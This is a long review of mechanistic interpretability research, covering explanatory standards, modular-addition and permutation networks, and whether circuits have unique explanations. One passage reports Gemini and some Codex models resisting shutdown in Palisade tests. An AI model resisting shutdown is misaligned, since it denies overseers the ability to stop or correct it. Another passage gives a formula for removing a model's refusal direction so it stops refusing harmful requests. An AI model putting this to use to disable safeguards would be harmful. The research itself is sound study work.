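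Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to several methods, and compact proofs do best overall. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats the members of each group alike, is simple and testable, but it is usually inaccurate and provides no causal steps. Sparse autoencoders are testable, and one set of features has to account for every activation in a layer. But they can be easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the model's output and researchers can keep adding more. Circuits give testable causal accounts, but researchers usually study them one behaviour at a time, without general laws about which circuits to expect.

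These scores are judgements on a three-point scale about what each method encourages. The framework includes formulas, but nobody has used them to calculate the co-explanation of a particular circuit. People using the framework also have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, though simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary are listed as the most important virtues. The framework does show that the steering vector, though useful, lacks an account of why it works, so a failed prediction would have little to contradict.

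### Predictions about new cases

Lee and colleagues propose a shorter list. A claim about a model should be falsifiable. It should also be reproducible, which means that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small disturbances don't change the result. And it should predict what will happen under new conditions. They rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
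|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models decide using concepts that human experts have labelled, and attention maps show which words a model attends to. None of the rated families of methods meets all three standards. Autoencoders fail the reproducibility standard because the features they find depend on the text used to train them. The ratings are judgements and leave out circuits and causal abstraction, so they don't show that every method falls short.

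Lee and colleagues use machine translation to show why prediction matters. Spanish requires a choice between "el doctor" and "la doctora" even when the English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. Suppose all the doctors in the available text are men, all the men are doctors, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men. Switching it off would have the same effect on this text either way. A sentence about a male teacher would distinguish the two explanations, because only a neuron that detects men should respond. The distinction also matters for repairing the model, because removing a neuron that detects men would damage correct translations.

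Pragmatists can accept this example, because their idea of usefulness includes such tests. DeepMind's team says a proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention, and that a correct prediction is evidence of real understanding. One of its examples is the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If the claim is right, removing that direction should make the model stop refusing. This means replacing an activation a with a − (a·r)r, where r is the direction scaled to length 1. The intervention works, which supports the claim but doesn't show how the model decides that a request is harmful.

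How much a success counts as evidence for an explanation depends on how likely it was without the explanation. Suppose researchers use an explanation to pick the only one of ten changes to a prompt that will stop some behaviour. A guess would have had a one-in-ten chance, so the success makes the explanation up to ten times as likely relative to guesswork. If nine of the ten changes would have worked, the success is almost no evidence. Similarly, if researchers try many steering vectors and keep the best, its success on the examples they used to choose it is weak evidence, and they need to test it on others.

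The explanation that Gemini resisted shutdown because it was confused passed a test of this kind when clarifying the instructions stopped the behaviour. Palisade, a group that studies AI risks, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instructions. DeepMind's team could not examine those models, but suggests that training on code may lead them to treat the shutdown script as a puzzle. Confusion may explain Gemini's behaviour but not that of Codex, which the success with Gemini alone could not have shown.

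## Modular addition: one behaviour explained in several ways

Researchers have tried almost every kind of explanation on small networks that do modular addition, which makes these networks a good test of whether the kinds compete. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2, which is addition modulo 12. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

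Most of the experiments use a prime modulus, such as 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary labels, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5, and scores every possible answer. These networks never see any other arithmetic, so they can't reuse ordinary addition as Llama-3.1-8B could for its month sums.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

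The mechanistic account has three steps. The network first represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency, and it says how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is right.

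With only one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answers. On the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 9, which is 2, scores 1, and its neighbour, 3, scores cos 30° = 0.87. With k = 5, each hour covers 150 degrees, so 3 scores −0.87. If we add each answer's two scores, the right answer has a total of 2 and the best wrong answers, 0 and 4, have a total of 1. The network in the experiment added up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

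Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. The researchers also ablated parts of the signal passing from the neurons to the output. The loss halved when they kept only the ten directions that carry the five frequencies. It rose to 5.27 when they removed those directions, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving each of the 113 answers equal probability.

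The account also helps explain the delay. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed using only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on the training pairs without them. Both measures began to change after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs improved. The network was therefore building the rotation method while still relying on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when this would happen, and their measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

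### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and argued that similar networks can use a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention that always gave both numbers equal weight. The clock method requires multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), which ordinary attention can do, but fixed attention can only add.

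On their account, the network with fixed attention takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. For 5 and 9 on the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees, halfway from the centre to the edge. For 0 and 2 it lies at 30 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through the centre from 30 to 210 degrees, and doubling either angle gives the position of 2. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to the lines look like slices of pizza. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

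The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0. In the formula for the score,

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

the first factor is 1 for 7 and 7, 0.5 for 5 and 9, and 0 for opposite numbers. The clock has no such factor.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. Accuracy with one circle was 33%, and the failures occurred at particular values of a − b. Accuracy rose to 91% with three circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually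 not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention across the range between the two designs. The networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

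### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they look. The first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. On the twelve-hour clock, we can find 5 + 9 from remainders alone. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 for which this is true.

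A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the networks can only approximate this. Each neuron responds to a run of neighbouring numbers on its frequency's circle, which narrows down the answer. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few frequencies together give one answer a much higher score than the rest.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of its score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. They also counted the frequencies in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. The theorem assumes that every neuron responds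 to a single frequency, which they checked across many networks.

On this view, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can search a list in the same order but store it differently. This is consistent with everything Zhong and colleagues measured. The abstract description covers more networks, but it doesn't predict that one of them will do worse on opposite numbers.

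The second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), leaves less room for agreement. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. A clock should instead give a ring, because it keeps only the angle of the sum.

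They also prove that a ring can't occur if each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b and the shifts of the two waves have the same distribution. The only possible shapes are then the disc and a torus that keeps the two numbers separate. Networks without attention that receive the two numbers side by side produced the torus. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

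I think the best evidence against the clock is the shape measured in the released network. The theorem is weaker evidence because it assumes that the neurons' inputs are sums, while the clock requires products. The older evidence for rotation is mostly compatible with the disc. Nanda and colleagues found products of sines and cosines in the neurons' outputs, but a neuron that receives a sum can produce products itself. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb), for example, produces the term 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), and ReLU has a similar effect. Whether attention does any of the multiplying is still disputed. Zhong and colleagues also found that the two networks' output scores depended on a − b to very different degrees, which still needs an explanation.

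A network's method can also look more complicated than it is because of how researchers analyse it. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and when the numbers are ordered by exponent, the networks turn out to use only a few frequencies.

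### Networks that combine permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other. The order matters, so combining rearrangements is a harder task than addition. Researchers have given different explanations of networks trained on it.

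Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation account to other groups. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. An irreducible representation can't be split into smaller ones. For addition on a clock, these are rotations at a single frequency. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns its inputs a and b into such matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each answer c by multiplying the product by the matrix for the inverse of c and adding up the diagonal entries. For rotations this gives 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

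In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and reported a different algorithm. They found neurons whose inputs depend only on which coset an element belongs to. A coset is the set formed by combining every element of a smaller group inside the larger one with the same fixed element. For example, the rearrangements that leave the first object in place form a smaller group. Following each of them with one fixed rearrangement that moves the first object to the third place gives the coset of all rearrangements that send it there. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside that coset.

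Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams observed something real but neither explained how the neurons together produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account required certain inputs to cancel but did not establish what happens when they don't, and many choices of weights would fit it.

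In the simplest version of the new account, the network uses 25 neurons, one for each pair of starting and final places. Suppose the network must work out the result of rearrangement y followed by rearrangement x. It assigns a different number to each of the five places an object can occupy between the two rearrangements. The neuron for "from 1 to 3" takes the number of the place that x moves to 3 and subtracts the number of the place where y puts the object that started at 1. If the result is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves 1 to 3.

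The right answer never loses points. If doing y and then x moves 1 to 3, both numbers belong to the same place, so their difference is zero. The same is true of the right answer's other four moves. For a wrong answer, some of the five differences aren't zero, but all five add up to zero because each place in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At least one difference must therefore be positive, so the wrong answer loses points.

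This method also explains the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one of S₅'s two irreducible representations with four-by-four matrices much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit for the common one needs as few as 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least 100. The order in which networks favour the other representations also follows the minimum number of neurons needed.

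### What the bounds added

Wu and colleagues turned the explanations into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the new account exactly. In that network, the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so they had to run it only once. They then calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. The proof covers every pair of inputs for which this limit is smaller than the margin.

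They tried this on 100 perfectly accurate networks trained on S₅. The new account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. Computing this guarantee took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The account based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful bound from the older account based on representations either.

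A bound of zero doesn't refute the coset account. All 100 networks had the cosets that Stander and colleagues described and the single representations that Chughtai and colleagues described. But weights that would give wrong answers could also fit these facts, and a proof has to allow for such weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they turned the coset account into a proof.

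Interventions had not distinguished between the explanations. Stander and colleagues changed parts of their networks to test the coset account, and the results agreed with it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results still agreed with it. The high bounds are therefore better evidence for the new account than those interventions were for the coset account.

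Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds did not follow the new account. In some, the numbers assigned to the places in between differed from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the neurons were missing. By their count, the account holds for 55% of the networks, with an average bound of 91.7%. Someone who had checked only for cosets and single representations would have concluded that all 100 networks work the same way.

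### Why one frequency per neuron

None of this explains why a neuron uses one frequency, when other weights also solve the task. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an optimality account, based on networks that maximise the margin. The margin is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the pair of inputs where that lead is smallest. Scaling up all the output weights increases the lead, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same total size.

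For a single neuron, the quantity to maximise is larger when the weights are concentrated on one frequency. This quantity is a sum over frequencies, in which each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights. If the neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product of three strengths falls by a factor of about 2.8. The two products together come to 71% of what a single frequency would give.

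The theorem says that in every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron has exactly one frequency, and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. It assumes that:

- the network has one hidden layer, no attention and no biases;
- each neuron squares its input;
- there are at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is a prime modulus greater than 2;
- the data include every pair of numbers;
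- the size of the weights is measured by an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes.

An earlier theorem connects this to training by showing that, as the penalty on the weights gets weaker, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds that solution, but experiments by Morwani and colleagues suggest that it does in their setting. Their trained networks came close to the predicted margin, and almost all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons and the ordinary penalty, the share at one frequency was around 90%, which the theorem doesn't explain. The theorem also can't explain why a network gets unseen pairs right, since it assumes that the network was trained on every pair.

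A similar theorem covers other groups, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. It requires a condition that holds for the groups of rearrangements of up to five objects. In the resulting networks, each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and every representation except the trivial one appears.

### How training picks the frequency

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied the training of two-layer networks whose neurons square their input and whose weights start very small. They represented each number by a pattern made of several waves, and showed that their approximation of training learns the waves from strongest to weakest. An experiment with waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5 followed this order. They have no general proof that the approximation matches real training. The rule also gives no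 order for the usual experiments, where numbers are represented by arbitrary labels and all the waves have the same strength.

In that case, the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove for squaring neurons trained on every pair of inputs that the frequencies within a neuron compete. The frequency that wins starts out strongest and has the best-aligned waves in the input and output weights.

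A simplified version of the equations shows why a small advantage is enough. A frequency's strength in each of three sets of weights grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the other two. If all three strengths equal s, then ds/dt = Cs² − λs, where C sets the speed of learning and λ is the weight decay. With C = 1 and λ = 0, a frequency that starts at 0.02 reaches 0.2 at time 45, while one that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.018. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 11. With weight decay, a frequency that starts below λ/C shrinks.

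This competition offers a different explanation for why every frequency appears. He et al. trained 512 neurons to add modulo 23, where there are only 11 frequencies. If each neuron settles on one at random, all 11 will almost certainly appear, whether or not using all of them gives the largest margin. Margin maximisation may therefore describe the result of training without explaining why training produces it.

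In a follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the result to every finite group. With probability one, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation, or with that representation and its mirror image where the matrices contain complex numbers. The proof again covers two-layer networks with squaring neurons, trained on the complete table by an idealised form of gradient descent. The researchers also prove how the neurons together produce the right answer, but only for groups where order doesn't matter, as in addition.

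Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that such proofs begin by writing the weights as waves, and so assume that waves are the right description. They derive the waves from the training data, which makes their account statistical. The counts of pairs that explain the circle of months don't help here, because if we know only that the first number is 5, every answer is equally likely. The information is in how all three numbers occur together. When the first number is 5, the answer is always 5 more than the second number. For each first number, the table of second numbers against answers is therefore circulant, like the table of scores for the seasons, but with a single entry in each row. The same waves are eigenvectors of all these tables, so the frequencies develop almost independently.

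This derivation holds only while the weights are small, and it assumes each neuron uses a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Wang and colleagues tested the role of weight decay on data in which a tenth of the training answers were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers and got no new pairs right. With a little, it learned both the rule and the random answers. With more, it kept the rule but forgot the random answers, and with twice as much again, it failed to learn. Before training, the method also predicted which frequencies a network would use for XOR, an operation on binary digits. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) similarly tries to use the multiplication table of the group S₅ to compute where training will end up.

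### Where the accounts conflict

Most of these accounts answer different questions about a trained network. The clock, the pizza and the 25-neuron circuit are accounts of how it computes its answer, while Wang and colleagues address what in the data gave rise to the waves. The margin theorem and the work on competing frequencies address why training arrived at this solution. Someone could accept an account of each kind without contradiction.

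Researchers can check whether the behaviour holds on new inputs more easily here than for a language model, because the complete table is small enough to test. For about half of the S₅ networks, the bounds guarantee something about accuracy without requiring a check of every entry. None of the other accounts gives such a guarantee for a particular network.

The clearest contradiction is between two mechanistic accounts of the same released network. Zhong and colleagues say that attention multiplies the two inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find that the neurons receive a simple sum. One test would be to fix the attention at its average values and see whether the network can still add.

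The margin theorem requires all 56 frequencies for a modulus of 113, while the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The two explanations don't conflict, because the theorem doesn't cover that transformer, which has attention, ReLU neurons and trainable embeddings. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer to a simple network was enough to make it use far fewer frequencies. To explain the transformer's behaviour as optimal, researchers would have to start from a different optimization problem, and nobody has yet shown that five frequencies are the best solution to it.

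## Whether a network has only one correct explanation

Experiments can settle some disagreements about how a network works, such as whether its attention multiplies two inputs or adds them. In other cases, several explanations pass every test the researchers apply. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the stated tests. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different patterns in the data, so that enough data would show which values are right.

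Whether a network has only one correct explanation matters only for explanations that compete. Two explanations compete if they have the same aim and level of detail but differ about which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs.

### Two paths to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input. The output, Y, is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X.

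Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit behind this behaviour by setting everything outside a proposed circuit to 0. A component outside the circuit stays at 0 even when the researcher intervenes on it in the full network. There are four possible circuits:

| | Output in normal use | Output when A is set to 1 | Output when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | X | 1 | X |
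| B alone | X | X | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| The full network | X | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary faithfulness test covers only normal use, and three of the four circuits pass it perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Ablating one component at a time in the full network is also misleading, because removing either A or B leaves the output unchanged as long as the other is still there. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and self-repair in language models is a less clear-cut case of it.

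Setting single components to 1 does leave only one explanation, the circuit with both components. When A is set to 1, the full network outputs 1 whatever the input is, but the circuit with B alone still outputs X. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that pass them all. In this example it is obvious which tests to add, but a language model has thousands of components, and a backup route may work only on certain inputs, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

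### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list every explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

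They first looked for every circuit that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates. There were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Next they started from an algorithm and looked for activations that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways of assigning their variables to its activations.

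As the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. The counts for the first method are too low, because the search skipped the largest circuits. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

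These numbers overstate how much the explanations conflict. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one dispensable connection, and the same algorithm counts twice if it is found in two places. The network with two paths therefore has three explanations, although it is easy to describe completely. The result about algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the two algorithms for XOR involve different intermediate steps and both passed the strictest available test.

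Networks this small may also be unusual, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger one they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models needs to show why.

### Circuits that depend on the analyst

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether different searches lead to the same one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) considers what this means for regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic. If a provider used a circuit to do this, a second competent analyst should reach a compatible conclusion.

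Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation type, score, size threshold and prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. In 8,279 cases, no circuit met the size threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program produced a short statement of the circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

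Two settings chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the settings, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the share of pairs that disagreed fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the searches do find something. The remaining disagreement was about which part of the network produces the behaviour. Requiring every analyst to use the same score reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single setting, but still left 59% of the original statements in disagreement.

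"Early" and "late" may describe two parts of the same process in this case. In the mechanism that researchers worked out by hand, some heads detect the repeated name and later ones copy the other name. A search that keeps very few connections might find one end of this process, while a broader search finds mostly the other. The program that wrote the statements had to choose a single part of the network.

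Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found that circuits vary, but concluded that the variation is mostly harmless. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a series of words, some unrelated words and then the start of the series again, and the model has to continue the series. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits.

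Circuits for rare words differed from circuits for common ones, but circuits from repeated searches with equally common words also differed from one another. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches of the same kind. Yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's prompts as on its own. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use. Connections found in only one condition helped 81% to 97% as much in the other conditions as in their own. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same mechanism.

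Such tests might be unable to detect a second mechanism. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. This time, connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms.

The circuits in the copying task were not perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

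### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Mahale considered whether the differing circuits in GPT-2 were also interchangeable and concluded that they were not. Interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, about what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

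The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they compared different sorts of circuit. Makou and colleagues mainly used one search method, with one threshold for each model. Outside the smallest model, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits came from six methods, and many hardly did the task. The smallest were right on about 51% of prompts, no better than guessing between the two names. Comparing two circuits that perform at chance can't show whether GPT-2 has one mechanism or several.

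Weak circuits are at most part of the reason, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the circuits were right 95% of the time. The studies also measured different things. Makou and colleagues relied mostly on average accuracy. They also report that pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would match in 82% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The reported range therefore doesn't show that their circuits make the same mistakes.

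Both results could be right if the circuits share a way of reaching correct answers but make errors for different reasons. That would fit the earlier finding that the hand-built indirect-object circuit reproduces nearly all of GPT-2's correct answers but few of its errors.

Makou and colleagues also moved activations between prompts with rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the moved activation at least 94% of the time. This is good evidence that the models handle both kinds of word in the same way. But the experiment used the full models, so it doesn't show that the extracted circuits are equivalent. A better comparison would test whether Mahale's circuits can replace one another, using only those that closely match GPT-2, including its errors.

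### Groups of neurons that each change the answer

Another way to look for rival explanations is to start from a group of neurons that changes a model's answer and test whether parts of the group are enough. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about who the main character is, the model tended to answer Simba. This worked for 28 of 32 questions across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had the same effect.

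A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the model's preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference on their own. This was much more common when the model's confidence in its answer had been low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the data.

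Two separate subsets can belong to one mechanism. Suppose each of the 12 neurons supplied a fifth of the effect needed to change the answer. Any six would be enough, and so would the other six, but the best description would be a single mechanism with 12 contributors. The effects in these models did roughly add up this way. The experiment still rules out the claim that the whole group is necessary.

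A group of neurons can also pass the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. In a separate test on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations on questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and Yavuz found no sign that it was about any particular country.

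### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Interchange interventions are a stricter test than comparing outputs, but they depend on a map that matches the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, however complicated, then under fairly general conditions almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this result as showing that the method can produce explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

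A made-up network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, x and y, and stores them as one number, h = 2x + y. It outputs 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5, and 0 otherwise, so it computes XOR.

One algorithm first works out whether at least one input is 1 (P) and whether both inputs are 1 (Q), then outputs 1 if P is true and Q is false. A map can label h = 0 as neither true, h = 1 and h = 2 as only P true, and h = 3 as both true. Some interventions require Q to be true and P false, which no real input produces. The algorithm outputs 0 in that case, so the map can assign the combination to h = 4, where the network also outputs 0. With this assignment, every intervention has the predicted effect.

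The rival algorithm first works out "only x is 1" and "only y is 1", and outputs 1 if either is true. A second map matches h = 2 to "only x is 1", h = 1 to "only y is 1", and h = 0 and h = 3 to neither. It assigns the impossible case where both are true to h = 1.5, where the network outputs 1. This algorithm also gets a perfect score. But the network combines the inputs into one number and checks whether that number is in the middle of the range, so it follows neither algorithm's steps.

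Researchers usually avoid this by requiring the map to be linear, so that each variable has its own directions in the space of activations. Here there is only one direction, which can't be divided between two variables, so both algorithms fail. The restriction lets the test rule out some algorithms again, but it is an assumption about how networks store information. It would also reject the true statement that h stores both x and y.

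Researchers can also limit how flexible the map is, or check that it doesn't work equally well on a random network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an algorithm to account for the whole network, with a causal reason for anything it leaves out. None of these restrictions guarantees a single explanation. The small XOR networks matched more than one algorithm even though each variable had to have separate neurons.

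### Whether one explanation is the true one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is one ideal explanation of what a network does on a given set of inputs. They call it the ur-explanation, and it consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is good to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation at every layer. They defend the idea with the argument that success would otherwise be a miracle, which they apply to networks as well as to explanations. Networks predict new data so well, they argue, that their internal structure probably corresponds to real structure in the world.

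Requiring an explanation to match the network at every layer eliminates many rivals. In the network with two paths, it rules out the circuit with A alone, which sets B to 0 although B copies the input in the network. But the argument from success only gives a reason to trust an explanation that succeeds, and doesn't help to choose between two that succeed equally. A computation always has one complete record, but researchers want something shorter, and there may be several good ways to shorten it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network might implement one particular algorithm, but points out that researchers who believe this still need tests that single it out.

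Another reply is that explanations may differ in detail but match at a more abstract level. The clock and the pizza may be two versions of one algorithm, and the circuits for copying words share a core. In the two-path example, the shared description is that the network copies its input. But this description doesn't predict what happens if A fails. The circuit with A alone predicts that the output will always be 0, while the circuit with B alone correctly predicts no change.

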